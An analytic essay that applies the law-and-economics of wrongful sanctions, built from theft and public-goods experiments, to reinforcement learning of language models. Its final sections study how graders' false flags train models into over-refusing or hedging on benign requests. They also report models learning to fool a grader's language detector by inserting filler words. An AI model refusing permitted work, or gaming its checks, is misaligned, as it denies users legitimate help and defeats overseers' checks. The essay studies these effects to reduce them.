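The prediction of excessive care depends on making careless people pay even for harm that would have happened if they had taken proper care. Schwartz describes an objection by Marcel Kahan and Mark Grady, who assume that a careless person pays only for harm that proper care would have prevented. In Kahan's example, a cricket ground needs a fence to protect passers-by. The best height is ten feet, but every court wrongly demands eleven. If the owner builds a ten-foot fence, he is liable only for balls that pass between ten and eleven feet, since an eleven-foot fence wouldn't have stopped the higher ones. The extra foot costs more than the harm those balls do, so he builds the ten-foot fence and pays for that harm.

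Calfee and Craswell reach the same result for damages of this kind. Someone who falls slightly short of the standard then owes almost nothing, and so has little reason to take more care than it requires. Uncertainty can still cause under-compliance, because people who take too little care may escape liability.

Kahan and Grady's assumption suits cases where a court can tell what proper care would have prevented, as it can from a ball's height. It is much harder to tell whether a pedestrian would have escaped injury if a car had been going five miles per hour slower. Schwartz reports that courts often ignore the question in such cases and make the driver pay for all of the harm. A flat fine has the same effect, since it is the same amount however far someone falls short of the standard. The argument that uncertainty leads to excessive care is therefore strongest for flat fines and for harms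 whose causes are hard to separate.

### Smaller damages

Lower damages weaken a firm's reason to keep a safety margin. In the 5% row of the leak example, reducing damages to 80% of the harm gives the firm the right incentive. But the same reduction would further weaken the incentive of a firm in the 20% row, which already has too little reason to make the alteration. Its saving from the alteration would fall from $5,000 to $4,000, when the right amount is $10,000. A court that can't tell the two firms apart has to choose which firm's incentive to improve.

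Lowering a flat fine can be even riskier. In the factory example with σ = 1, cutting the fine from 100 to 20 removes only 0.7 units of unnecessary care, and cutting it below about 12.2 makes the factory stop taking care. With σ = 5, a cut from 20 to 18 is enough to make it stop.

Calfee and Craswell's formula for the best flat fine divides the harm that the last unit of care prevents by the amount that unit reduces the probability of a fine. With σ = 1, this gives a fine of about $2,500. The factory would gain nothing from a small change from 10 units, but it would rather risk a $2,500 fine than spend $10,000 on care. The formula works only if people can't do better by taking no care at all.

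They also suggest changing only the penalty for a slight violation. Damages would start at a chosen amount and rise in line with the additional harm. A lower starting amount reduces the reward for keeping a margin, while serious violators still pay for the extra harm they do. The right starting amount is higher for people who would otherwise take too little care, so a single amount can't suit everyone either.

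Another of their schemes removes the conflict by charging people who fall short of the standard for the extra harm and paying people who exceed it the value of the harm avoided. One more unit of care is then worth exactly the harm it prevents, wherever the court sets the standard, so the scheme corrects both excessive and insufficient care. Unlike Png's subsidy, it doesn't require the authority to know how often courts make mistakes. But everyone would have to come to court, including people who had taken enough care.

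### A different standard

If people add a margin to what the law requires, lawmakers can set a lower standard. With a fine of 20 and σ = 1, an official standard of 8 leads the factory to take 10 units of care. With σ = 5, a standard of about 5.2 would produce the same care. But under that lower standard, a factory whose inspector was accurate to within about one unit (σ = 1) would take only 7.2 units.

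The usual correction for people who take too little care is a stricter standard. Craswell imagines firms that allow a 1.5% risk of a toxic leak when the best level is 1%. Lowering the permitted risk to 0.75% makes a court more likely to hold such a firm liable, which gives the firm more reason to reduce the risk. Relaxing the standard to help people who take too much care would usually make these firms even less careful.

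But tightening the standard can reduce care. Calfee and Craswell find that people who exceed the nominal standard always take more care when it is tightened, though the increase is generally smaller than the change in the standard. People below it can take less care if, under the stricter standard, an extra unit of care does much less to lower their chance of liability. The factory that takes no care at σ = 7 is an extreme case, because relaxing its standard from 10 to 6.4 raises its care from 0 to 10 units. Enforcers therefore need to know whether careless people think the standard is too lax or have decided that they can't meet it reliably.

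Kolstad and colleagues consider adding a compulsory minimum level of care that regulators enforce without error, while courts remain free to demand more. Firms then know that no court will accept less than the minimum, so they expect stricter courts on average and take more care. The extra care helps if firms were taking too little and makes things worse if they were already taking too much. Kolstad and colleagues conclude that when a minimum is useful, regulators should generally set it below the best level of care, because the threat of liability will lead firms to make up the difference.

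A minimum requirement can also lead to too much care. If the factory with σ = 7 has to take at least 3 units of care, taking exactly 3 costs it 19.8 on average, while taking 13.6 costs it 19.7. The requirement therefore moves the factory from taking no care to taking over a third more than it should.

### Clearer rules

Clearer rules and more accurate measurement reduce σ. Calfee and Craswell's companion article, *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984), discusses changes in the amount of uncertainty. In the factory example, reducing σ from 5 to 1 lowers care from 14.8 units to 12.0, and reducing it from 7 to 1 raises care from zero to 12.0. Both factories move closer to the best level, which no single change to the fine would achieve for both.

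Partly reducing uncertainty about the standard can turn too little care into too much. When σ falls from 7 to 5, the factory goes from taking no care to taking 14.8 units. Kolstad and colleagues' result implies a similar path for firms that respond gradually, since they take too little care when uncertainty is large and too much when it is small. The excess shrinks as uncertainty disappears, and at σ = 0.1 the factory takes 10.3 units.

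Polinsky and Shavell show that when liability depends on fault and courts never make mistakes, a fine above the harm doesn't distort behaviour, because people who meet the standard never pay it. The size of the fine then hardly matters, provided it is large enough to make people comply. Heavy penalties are therefore much safer for rules that people can be certain of obeying, such as a requirement to file a form by a fixed date, than for a duty to be reasonable.

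Uncertainty also raises costs for the people who face it, even when it barely changes what they do. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, use this to explain why large companies lobby for clearer rules and accept stricter ones in return. The factory would do the same, because a standard of 10 with σ = 5 costs it 18.2 on average, while a standard of 15 with σ = 1 costs it 17.5. But under the stricter standard it would take 17.0 units of care, which is further above the best level than before. A company's support for a clearer rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule requires the right amount of care.

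## What experiments and field data show about people

Crime statistics are a poor guide to how people respond to false positives. Rizzolli and Stanca point out that convictions may rise because there is more crime, because more innocent people are convicted, or because fewer guilty people are acquitted. Economists therefore use laboratory games in which they set the error rates and pay participants according to their choices.

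### Stealing when the check makes mistakes

Rizzolli and Stanca ran a theft game with 192 undergraduates in Milan. Each participant decided whether to steal €10 from an anonymous partner, without knowing how much the partner had. Everyone made this decision before the computer randomly assigned the roles of thief and victim. A check followed, and anyone found guilty paid a €10 fine. Thieves kept the stolen money even if they were fined.

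In the first study, 48 participants chose under several combinations of error rates. When they started with €10 and the check was always right, the fine cancelled the gain from stealing, and 29.2% stole. When the check missed half of all thieves, 81.3% stole. When it caught every thief but also fined half of the honest participants, 86.5% stole. With both error rates at 25%, the figure was 77.1%. In all three cases with errors, stealing paid €5 more on average than staying honest.

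False positives clearly weakened the reason to comply, but how much stealing increased depends heavily on the game's design. Without errors, stealing and honesty paid the same, so a small change in payoffs could change many decisions. With errors, stealing could never leave a participant worse off. For example, if the check fined half of the honest participants, an honest person with €10 ended up with either €10 or nothing, while a thief always ended up with €10. Anyone who cared only about money would have stolen. The game therefore measures how much it takes to overcome people's reluctance to steal, and its percentages can't be applied to burglary or tax fraud.

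### Why false positives did more damage

In the second study, each of 144 participants made a single choice. Among those who started with €10, 75.0% stole when half of thieves escaped, and 91.7% stole when half of honest participants paid a wrongful fine. The average gain from stealing was €5 in both groups, so by Png's reasoning the two rates should have been the same.

Rizzolli and Stanca had expected wrongful fines to have a larger effect than wrongful acquittals, partly because of risk aversion. To a risk-averse person, €10 matters more when he has little money. A wrongful fine takes an honest participant from €10 to nothing, while a wrongful acquittal leaves a thief with €20 instead of €10, so a risk-averse person would feel the fine more. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain, adds to this effect because the fine leaves the honest participant with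 less than he started with. They also suggest that people who treat the law as a guide to right conduct may stop doing so when an authority punishes them for following it.

The experimenters varied the starting money to separate risk aversion from the other two explanations. Some participants started with nothing and faced false negatives, so a successful theft took them from €0 to €10. Others started with €20 and faced false positives, so a wrongful fine took them from €20 to €10. The table shows the share who stole in each group.

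| Type of error | Error decides between €0 and €10 | Error decides between €10 and €20 |
|---|---|---|
| Half of thieves escape the fine | 94.4% | 75.0% |
| Half of honest participants pay it | 91.7% | 77.8% |

Within each column, the two theft rates differ by one participant out of 36. Participants stole more when the error determined whether they went home with anything, regardless of the type of error. This fits risk aversion. Loss aversion or a loss of guidance should have produced more theft in the bottom row of both columns, but there is no sign of this.

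But the groups were too small to rule out these explanations. Rizzolli and Stanca estimate the remaining difference between the two errors at zero, with a standard error of about six percentage points, so they could easily have missed a real difference of ten points. In the first column, nearly everyone stole anyway, which left little room for an increase. Starting money may also matter for reasons unrelated to risk, since someone with nothing may feel more entitled to steal than someone with €20.

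Explaining the results by risk aversion also raises a problem. Nicita and Rizzolli cite Rabin and Thaler's example of a person who always turns down an even chance of losing $10 or gaining $11. If ordinary risk aversion explained this, that person would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining any amount, however large. Nicita and Rizzolli conclude that ordinary risk aversion is a sound assumption only when the stakes affect a person's lifetime income, as a prison sentence does. A student with €10 in a game also has money outside it, so the next €10 should be worth almost the same in both columns. The results make sense only if participants considered the money in the game separately from everything else they owned.

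### Rare errors, guilt and indignation

Nicita and Rizzolli add that people give too much weight to small risks, an explanation that may matter more outside the laboratory. Under the weighting formula they use, a 99% chance of acquittal counts as only about 91%. Raising the rate of wrongful conviction from 1% to 2% lowers the weight on acquittal by another four points, while raising the rate of wrongful acquittal from 50% to 51% changes the corresponding weight by only half a point. The extra false positives would then weaken deterrence about eight times as much as the extra false negatives.

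Rizzolli and Stanca's game couldn't test how people treat small risks, because its errors occurred 25% or 50% of the time. Breath tests have false positive rates below 1%, and people's treatment of small risks should matter most at rates that low.

Nicita and Rizzolli also consider guilt, shame and indignation. Offenders feel guilt whether or not a court convicts them, and convicted people feel shame whether or not they are guilty. Both emotions make crime less attractive, but neither makes one type of error worse for deterrence than the other. Indignation makes wrongful convictions worse for deterrence than wrongful acquittals, because only the wrongly convicted feel it and the prospect of it makes honesty less attractive. The theft game was a partial test of indignation and found no visible effect. It did not test shame, since nobody learned who had paid a fine.

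A punishment other than a fine would help to separate these explanations. In *Wrongful convictions and non-monetary sanctions*, Rizzolli and Tremewan (2015) designed a version in which participants first earn €7 by moving sliders on a screen and can then take up to €5 from someone else. Anyone the check finds guilty has to move more sliders. If people dislike this work equally however much money they have, risk aversion over money no longer makes false positives worse than false negatives, and any remaining difference must come from something else, such as indignation. The draft contains only preliminary results from 77 observations, too few to settle the matter.

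### Fines in group projects

Other researchers have added errors to public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much money to keep and how much to put into a shared project. The group does best if everyone contributes everything, but each member does better by keeping the money. In these games, contributing corresponds to the lawful act and keeping the money to the offence.

Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2014), in *Judicial Error and Cooperation*, studied 390 economics students in Copenhagen, in groups of five. Each student received 20 points per round and could keep them or put them into a shared project, which paid every member 0.3 points for each point contributed. Some groups then faced a fine of 0.8 points for every point kept, which made contributing more profitable than keeping, and their average contribution rose from 24% of their points to 86%. Other groups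 faced a fine of 0.6 points, and their contributions roughly doubled even though keeping points was still more profitable.

The students then made one decision under false positives and another under false negatives, with errors occurring either 25% or 50% of the time. Regardless of how much they had contributed, students paid the largest possible fine after a false positive and no fine after a false negative. Contributions were 23% to 42% lower than in the round without errors. Repetition may explain part of the fall, because contributions in these games often drift downwards and Markussen and colleagues had no comparison group that repeated the error-free round.

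The two types of error reduced contributions by about the same amount, and Markussen, Putterman and Tyran (2016) report the same result in the journal version. The exception was in groups with the heavier fine and the 50% error rate, where students contributed 1.7 points less under false positives than under false negatives. Honest students stood to lose most from wrongful fines in those groups, so risk aversion could explain the difference, although one difference in four comparisons may be chance. The results don't show that false positives do less harm than false negatives, though Rizzolli and Tremewan cite the experiment for that claim.

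Markussen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Dickson, Gordon and Huber, in which another participant decided whom to punish. Contributions eventually fell faster under false positives than under false negatives, because the participants in charge punished less often when they knew they might be punishing somebody innocent. After the analysis accounted for this drop in punishment, a wrongful punishment and a wrongful escape had equal effects on later contributions. Judges and juries may also hesitate to convict, so false positives could weaken deterrence in a way that Png's condition leaves out.

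Many people don't respond to errors and fines as the theory assumes. In an experiment on fines and both types of error, Feess, Schramm and Wohlschlegel found that many participants ignored changes in the parameters or reacted much more to uncertainty than to the size of the fine. An average effect in any of these games can therefore combine strong responses from some people with no response from others.

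### When group members punish one another

In *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt*, Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni had 192 people in Bonn play ten rounds in groups of four. After each round, members saw a report of what every other member had contributed, and could punish somebody by paying one unit of money to take three from them. The reports were right 100%, 90% or 50% of the time, depending on the group, and a wrong report showed a random number. Less accurate reports make both types of error more common, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

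The table includes a group without punishment. The last two columns give the share of the possible gain from cooperation that groups achieved after paying for punishment.

| Reports correct | Punishment allowed | Average contribution, out of 20 | How often members punished | Gain achieved, rounds 1–5 | Gain achieved, rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | yes | 16.8 | 12.8% | 42% | 69% |
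| 90% | yes | 16.4 | 17.5% | 48% | 44% |
| 50% | yes | 11.3 | 25.2% | 12% | 8% |
| 50% | no | 8.8 | – | 54% | 34% |

In the experiment by Grechenig and colleagues, members punished twice as often when half of the reports were wrong, although each punishment was a little milder. Grechenig and colleagues had expected members to punish less when they trusted the reports less. Groups with unreliable reports would have earned more if nobody had been able to punish. When 90% of reports were right, contributions stayed high, but members' earnings still didn't grow as they did with perfect reports. Markussen and colleagues cite two other experiments, by Carpenter and by Ambrus and Greiner, in which poor information also made punishment between group members less effective.

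For each punishment point they received, members who had contributed less than average gave about 0.7 units more in the next round, while those who had contributed the average or more gave about 0.5 units less. Accuracy made no clear difference to these reactions, so mistaken punishment did harm mainly because it was more frequent.

Grechenig and colleagues conclude that where information is poor, the law should require strong proof or allow no sanctions. Their results are good evidence that people left to themselves will punish on weak evidence, but are less informative about courts, which have to apply a standard of proof and usually hear both sides. Group members in Bonn could also disagree about what deserved punishment, while a statute normally settles that in advance.

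### What people would pay to avoid a wrongful fine

These games mostly measure dilution, since participants can't leave. In the theft game, when the check fined half of the honest participants, an honest participant who started with €10 could expect to go home with €5. If participants could have taken €6 instead of playing, the number of honest people who accepted would have measured chilling. Thieves would have stayed, because stealing guaranteed €10, so false positives would have driven out only honest participants.

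One part of Markussen and colleagues' experiment comes closer to measuring chilling. The researchers asked students how much they would pay to replace false positives with equally frequent false negatives, or how much they would have to be paid to accept the opposite change. A student who cares only about average income should name the expected wrongful fine, which is the error rate multiplied by the largest possible fine. The table gives amounts in points.

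| Largest fine | Error rate | Expected wrongful fine | Average amount students named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 25% | 3 | 3.8 |
| 16 | 25% | 4 | 4.6 |
| 12 | 50% | 6 | 4.2 |
| 16 | 50% | 8 | 5.5 |

At the lower error rate, students named roughly the expected loss. When the error rate doubled, the amount they named rose by only about 14%. Students who did well on a short test of careful reasoning came closer to the predicted amounts, so the question may have confused some of the others.

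In the two-group calculation for setting a sanction, people's reluctance to act rises in proportion to their risk of a wrongful sanction. If people outside the laboratory react as weakly to a change in that risk as these students did, halving the false positive rate would restore fewer benign acts than the calculation predicts. But the students compared risks of 25% and 50%, so their answers are weak evidence about a change from 1% to 0.5%.

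In half of the sessions, Markussen and colleagues asked the students to guess how other participants would judge the two errors. Of these students, 58% guessed that others would call a false positive unfair or very unfair, compared with 45% for a false negative. Yet the amounts the students named can be explained by money alone, without any extra payment to avoid the injustice of a wrongful fine. This is further evidence against a large separate effect of indignation, at least when a computer makes the mistake and the loss is a few points.

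### Wrongful convictions in court records

Field data on wrongful convictions cover only the few that are later corrected. Sarel found that people whom US courts later exonerated had originally received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants. Among the exonerated, sentences were longer when the evidence had looked stronger, for instance because of a false confession or misleading forensic evidence. Both findings fit his model, in which lighter sentences for the innocent reduce the damage that false positives do to deterrence.

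Sarel's data isolate false positives, which most field data can't do, but they cover only the mistakes that were discovered. A conviction based on weak evidence may be easier to overturn, which would make the sentences of innocent people look lighter than they are. But people with long sentences have more time and reason to clear their names, which would make the sentences look heavier.

The comparison also shows how courts treat innocent defendants, but not how potential offenders respond. Sarel cites his own earlier empirical work to support the view that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. He also collects estimates of how often wrongful convictions happen, which range from 0.016% to 15%. Since researchers disagree this much, ordinary people are unlikely to know their own risk, so their behaviour must depend on what they believe it to be.

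### How common chilling is

None of these games or court records measures how much useful activity people gave up. Lando and Mungan argue that chilling occurs with only some crimes, so it can't be the reason criminal courts demand strong proof for all of them.

This seems right for murder and burglary, because few people would give up anything valuable to avoid being mistaken for a murderer. It is less convincing for offences that closely resemble useful work, such as predatory pricing or careless medical treatment. A patient can die even after good treatment, for example. Even if chilling is common in these areas, that would not explain why courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt in a murder trial. Researchers have to measure how common chilling is separately for each activity, and distinguish fear of mistakes from fear of liability in general.

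In medicine, the effect of false positives is difficult to isolate. A doctor who turns away high-risk patients avoids both wrongful blame for bad outcomes and deserved blame for mistakes. Economists often study defensive medicine by comparing doctors' decisions before and after a state limits the damages that patients can win. Such a limit reduces what careless doctors pay as well as what careful doctors pay by mistake, so the comparison measures the effect of liability as a whole. To isolate false positives, researchers would need a change that made courts better at recognising good treatment without altering damages or the number of justified claims.

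When a company first sells shares to the public and the price later falls, investors may sue over what the company told them. A company that fears such a suit may set a lower price, add warnings to its prospectus or decide not to sell shares. But companies with something to hide have the most to fear, so here too, a link between litigation risk and any of these choices doesn't show that honest companies fear mistaken sanctions.

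Students who face AI-text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote an essay, offer a cleaner case. An accurate detector would not flag a student who writes every word herself, so if she simplifies her sentences or stops using a grammar checker to avoid a flag, she must be responding to the risk of a false positive. These students are hard to identify because those who do use a language model also have a reason to disguise their style and to deny using one in a survey. Researchers could address this by comparing essays from classes with and without a detector, including only those whose typing history shows that the student wrote them.

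## How penalties on wrongly flagged outputs teach a model to refuse

A language model in training is like a student whose essays go through an AI-text detector, because its grader sometimes flags harmless outputs.

Reinforcement learning adjusts the model according to the grader's scores. In GRPO, a widely used method, the model produces several responses to the same request and the grader scores each one. The training program makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this to natural selection, because types of response that score above average spread and the others die out.

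### When answering stops paying

Suppose a helpful answer earns 1 and a refusal earns 0. If the grader flags an answer, the training program subtracts a penalty λ, leaving 1 − λ. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) defines a reward of this form for models that use software tools, subtracting λ for each forbidden action. Its training methods don't maximise that reward directly, however.

If the grader flags answers to a certain kind of request with probability *q*, an answer earns 1 − λ*q* on average. Answering therefore pays only if

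*q* < 1/λ

For example, suppose λ is 20 and the model answers a request four times and refuses it four times. If the grader flags one answer, the answers earn 1, 1, 1 and −19, and the average over all eight responses is −2. Each refusal earns 0, which is above average, so refusals become more likely.

The table applies the condition to six kinds of request, using invented flag rates. It shows the average reward for answering, and a negative number means that refusing gives a higher reward.

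| Request | Chance of a flag | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 20 | λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, ordinary | 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.975 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Benign, mentions a medicine | 4% | 0.96 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Benign, asks how to kill a computer process | 15% | 0.85 | 0.25 | −2 | −6.5 |
| Benign, asks how a historical poison worked | 60% | 0.4 | −2 | −11 | −29 |
| Harmful, open | 90% | 0.1 | −3.5 | −17 | −44 |
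| Harmful, disguised | 10% | 0.9 | 0.5 | −1 | −4 |

At λ = 1, the model does best by answering everything, including openly harmful requests. At λ = 5, it refuses openly harmful requests and the question about poison, but still answers disguised harmful requests. It refuses the disguised requests only when λ is above 10, and then it also refuses the question about the computer process. It stops answering the question about medicine once λ passes 25, and ordinary questions once λ passes 200.

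No penalty weight can make the model both refuse the disguised requests and answer all the benign ones, because the grader flags two of the benign classes more often than the disguised requests. This is worse than Kaplow's limiting case, in which the evidence against some innocent people is as strong as the evidence against the guilty.

The conflict also depends on harmful answers earning the same helpfulness reward of 1 as harmless ones. If a disguised harmful answer earned only 0.3 before any penalty, a λ just above 3 would deter it, and the model would refuse only one legitimate question, the one about poison. Developers can therefore reduce over-refusal by not rewarding harmful help, provided the helpfulness scorer can recognise it.

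### Testing the threshold

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, tested a condition of the same kind, which they trace to Chow's 1970 rule for when to answer and when to abstain. In their experiments, one response always earns *b*, and the other earns *r* if a checker accepts it, which happens with probability *p*. They predict that the model will keep attempting the second response if *pr* > *b*. The reward above fits their scheme for any λ greater than 1, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change comparisons within a group. If we add λ − 1, a refusal earns λ − 1, an unflagged answer earns λ and a flagged one earns nothing, so their condition becomes *q* < 1/λ.

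Bottman and Oblomkov trained models on logic puzzles, on finding bugs in programs, and on school maths problems where the model could reply "I don't know". Across seven conditions, no run above the threshold ended with the model giving up. Runs below it generally did, except when the model's attempts improved quickly enough during training. These results support the threshold as a first approximation, although the models were small and none of the rewards involved safety rules.

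They also left out a step of standard GRPO that divides each score by the spread of scores in its group, and they note that this step moves the threshold. The shift can be large when penalties are heavy. In a group with one answer and seven refusals, the answer's adjusted score is about 2.6 if the grader passes it and −2.6 if the grader flags it, for any λ above 1. On average, such groups make answering more likely whenever the chance of a flag is below 50%, so even a λ of 50 wouldn't make them discourage answers to disguised harmful requests. The 1/λ rule therefore applies to training methods that preserve the size of the penalty.

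### Random and systematic errors

The total number of mistaken flags matters less than how they are distributed. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call a grader's errors random if, among equally correct answers, they don't depend on the request or the wording of the answer. They call errors systematic if they do depend on these things. (Their graders look for correct answers instead of violations, so they call a wrongly rejected answer a false negative.)

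Suppose 90% of benign requests are the ordinary kind in the table, 8% mention a medicine, 1.5% concern computer processes and 0.5% concern poisons. The grader then wrongly flags about 1.3% of answers to benign requests overall. If these errors were random, every benign request would carry the same 1.3% risk. At λ = 20, answering any of them would earn about 0.74, so the model would answer them all. Because the errors in the table are systematic, the model instead refuses 2% of benign requests at the same λ.

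Random errors do more damage than systematic ones when the penalty is extreme. At λ = 100, a 1.3% risk of a false flag makes refusing score better than answering on every benign request, while under the systematic grader answering still scores better on the ordinary 90%. Random errors can make a model refuse all benign requests or none of them, but only systematic errors can teach it which ones to refuse.

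Safety classifiers, which developers can use as graders, make systematic errors. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a classifier that relies on surface wording and treats "kill" as unsafe in a question about stopping a computer process. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on harmless prompts containing words typical of attacks on language models. The classifier Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of the prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three, though two other classifiers flagged none. According to *GLiGuard* (2026), another classifier sometimes confuses mentioning a sensitive subject with endorsing harm, but some of its apparent errors were debatable because the test labelled some questions about lethal methods and covert poisoning as safe.

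A model can sometimes avoid a grader's systematic errors without refusing. In one of Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the grader rejected every English answer to a set of arithmetic problems. A Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and an OLMo model learned to insert repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. Neither model was rewarded for refusing, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have refused if refusal had been safer.

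Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments included a safe option. In one comparison slightly below the threshold, four runs used a real checker and four rewarded attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In all four checker runs, the model first moved towards the safe response, then recovered because its attempts improved. It had given up its attempts by the end of all four random-reward runs. By the same reasoning, a model may keep answering if it can learn which wording the grader accepts, but it cannot learn this from random flags.

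Heavy penalties need not make a model less useful when the grader is accurate. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), the training program penalized the model only when checks on its actions found a violation. After training, the model completed restricted tasks safely in 91.7% of attempts, up from 72.9%.

### Refusal, hedging and dilution

The driver who might fail a breath test while sober had three decisions to reconsider, and a model in training has close counterparts to all three. Refusing a benign request is like giving up a harmless trip, because the model loses the reward for helping but avoids a possible penalty.

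Hedging corresponds to excessive care. Suppose that adding warnings and leaving out details lowers the chance of a flag on the computer-process question from 15% to 2%, but lowers the reward for helpfulness from 1 to 0.6. If the penalty for a flag is λ, a full answer earns 1 − 0.15λ on average and a hedged one earns 0.6 − 0.02λ. The model does best to answer fully until λ reaches about 3, hedge until λ reaches 30, and refuse after that. Without the option of hedging, it would start refusing at about 6.7. Counting only refusals would therefore miss much of the effect of moderate penalties.

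Dilution occurs when a model can answer the same request either safely or harmfully. For example, a model asked about household chemicals might explain how to store them or how to make a dangerous mixture. If the grader flags 90% of the harmful answers and 15% of the safe ones, choosing the safe answer lowers the expected penalty by 0.75λ. Without the mistaken flags, it would lower it by 0.9λ. The factor 0.75 is the 1 − *εA* − *εC* in Polinsky and Shavell's condition for offending. If the harmful answer scored 0.3 more for helpfulness, λ would have to be above 0.4 for the safe answer to score higher after penalties, compared with 0.33 without the mistaken flags.

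Rad and colleagues derive the same factor for graders that make random errors. They predict that these errors slow learning without changing its eventual result, as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. If the sum is more than one, training makes the model worse. In experiments on writing Python programs, accuracy rose when the sum was below one and fell when it was above one.

Other results mostly agree. Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of grader errors in *Checking the Checkers*. In one, a Qwen model scored 75.9% on a maths test when trained without errors and 72.0% when the training program reversed the rewards for 40% of questions. A Llama model's performance collapsed when the program reversed only 30%. Gupta and Joshi also find that random errors can lower final accuracy when training has a fixed budget or a rule that keeps the model close to its starting point.

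As in law, raising the penalty corrects dilution but makes withdrawal worse. A developer who sees the model giving harmful answers may raise λ, even though part of the problem is that the grader also flags safe answers.

### Learning without foresight

A driver has to estimate the risk of a fine before setting out, and may misjudge it or dislike uncertainty. A model can learn to refuse a kind of request without knowing that penalties exist or representing any risk, because the training program changes it after each group of scores. Risk aversion, indignation and the weight that people give to small probabilities have no direct counterpart in this process.

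The effects of a mistaken penalty are also harder to reverse in a model than in people. If the police announce that they have replaced a faulty breath-testing device, sober drivers can return to the road the same evening. But a model that refuses a request 99% of the time will produce at least one answer in only about 8% of groups of eight responses. When all eight are refusals with the same score, the model has no difference in scores to learn from. Repairing the grader therefore restores answers slowly, and in Rad and colleagues' analysis this kind of training can't restore a response whose probability has fallen to zero. Developers may have to show the model examples of good answers instead.

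### When refusing has a cost

The law seldom fines people for staying at home, but a developer can penalise refusals. If every refusal loses ρ, answering pays when

*q* < (1 + ρ)/λ

With a flag penalty of λ = 20, adding a refusal penalty of ρ = 3 raises the cutoff from 5% to 20%. The model goes back to answering the computer-process question, but it also answers disguised harmful requests. Setting λ to 5 with no refusal penalty would give the same cutoff. Penalising all refusals equally therefore has the same effect as lowering the penalty for flags.

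A developer can do better by penalising refusals only for requests known to be harmless. Lawmakers usually lack this knowledge, but developers choose many of the training requests. At λ = 20, a penalty above 2 for refusing the computer-process question would make the model score higher by answering than by refusing, and the poison question would need a penalty above 11. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, Kim and Kumar (2026) mix harmless requests into training and reward helpful answers to them, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything.

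A model can learn to refuse far more often when its training does not penalise refusals. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small model with a reward that depended only on a safety classifier's output. The model's refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%, but was 5.3% when the reward also counted helpfulness and penalised refusals. The test set contained 2,000 harmful prompts and only 210 harmless ones, so many of the refusals under the first reward may have been correct.

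### Refusal triggers

Training adjusts parameters the model uses for all requests, so a penalty for one answer can change its response to requests the grader never evaluated. A fine on one firm, by contrast, doesn't change the expected fine of a firm in a different business. Bottman and Oblomkov observed this effect of training when they gave two code models three times the break-even reward for reporting bugs with proof. The models then called about half of all correct programs buggy, although those reports received no reward.

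Refusal can spread in the same way even when the safety labels are correct. In *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) examined how individual training examples change the parameters of a Llama 2 model. The changes from harmful examples were similar to each other, so they accumulated. They were also closer to the changes that would make the model refuse harmless requests resembling the harmful ones than to the changes that would make it answer them. Training a model to refuse a harmful request can therefore also make it more likely to refuse similar but harmless requests.

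*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a harmful request lead a model to refuse harmless ones. A prompt asking for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, also contains polite wording and the harmless idea of making a video. When developers train a model to refuse the whole prompt, the model may associate these harmless parts with refusal. Xue and colleagues call them refusal triggers.

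To isolate the triggers, the researchers asked GPT-4o to remove the harmful content from each harmful training request and keep the rest. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about getting documents from a cabinet legally and securely. The researchers checked that GPT-4o would answer each new request, then had it write three more versions, each less similar to the original than the last.

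They took a Llama 3 model after others had removed its earlier refusal training, and fine-tuned it on requests paired with the desired responses. The table shows the share of harmless requests that the fine-tuned model refused. In the last column, harmful requests paired with refusals received 20% of the weight, and ordinary requests paired with helpful answers received 80%.

| Harmless request | Before training | Harmful examples only | Harmful and ordinary examples |
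|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger taken from a harmful request | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Close paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One element removed | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several elements removed | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The last column is the most informative because a model that has seen only refusals may refuse almost anything. With ordinary examples included, refusals fell as requests became less similar to the harmful ones. In a Llama 2 model with a slightly different kind of fine-tuning, refusals also fell as similarity decreased, from 66.9% to 31.7%. Xue and colleagues also found that, in the Llama 2 model's internal representations, the harmless requests it refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove that the similarity caused the refusals.

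Their remedy is to train the model to answer the triggers. They replaced about 22,000 ordinary examples from the Alpaca dataset with 248 harmless requests derived from the harmful training data. The next table compares the two approaches. The lookalikes are hard cases from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that seem harmful.

| Model and training | Harmless examples used | Ordinary requests refused | School maths refused | Lookalikes refused | Harmful requests answered |
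|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | before training | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3, fine-tuning | matched | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% | 8.0% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | Alpaca | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | matched | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | before training | 3.3% | 0% | 10.4% | 90.7% |
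| Qwen2.5, fine-tuning | Alpaca | 43.3% | 30.4% | 99.6% | 0.5% |
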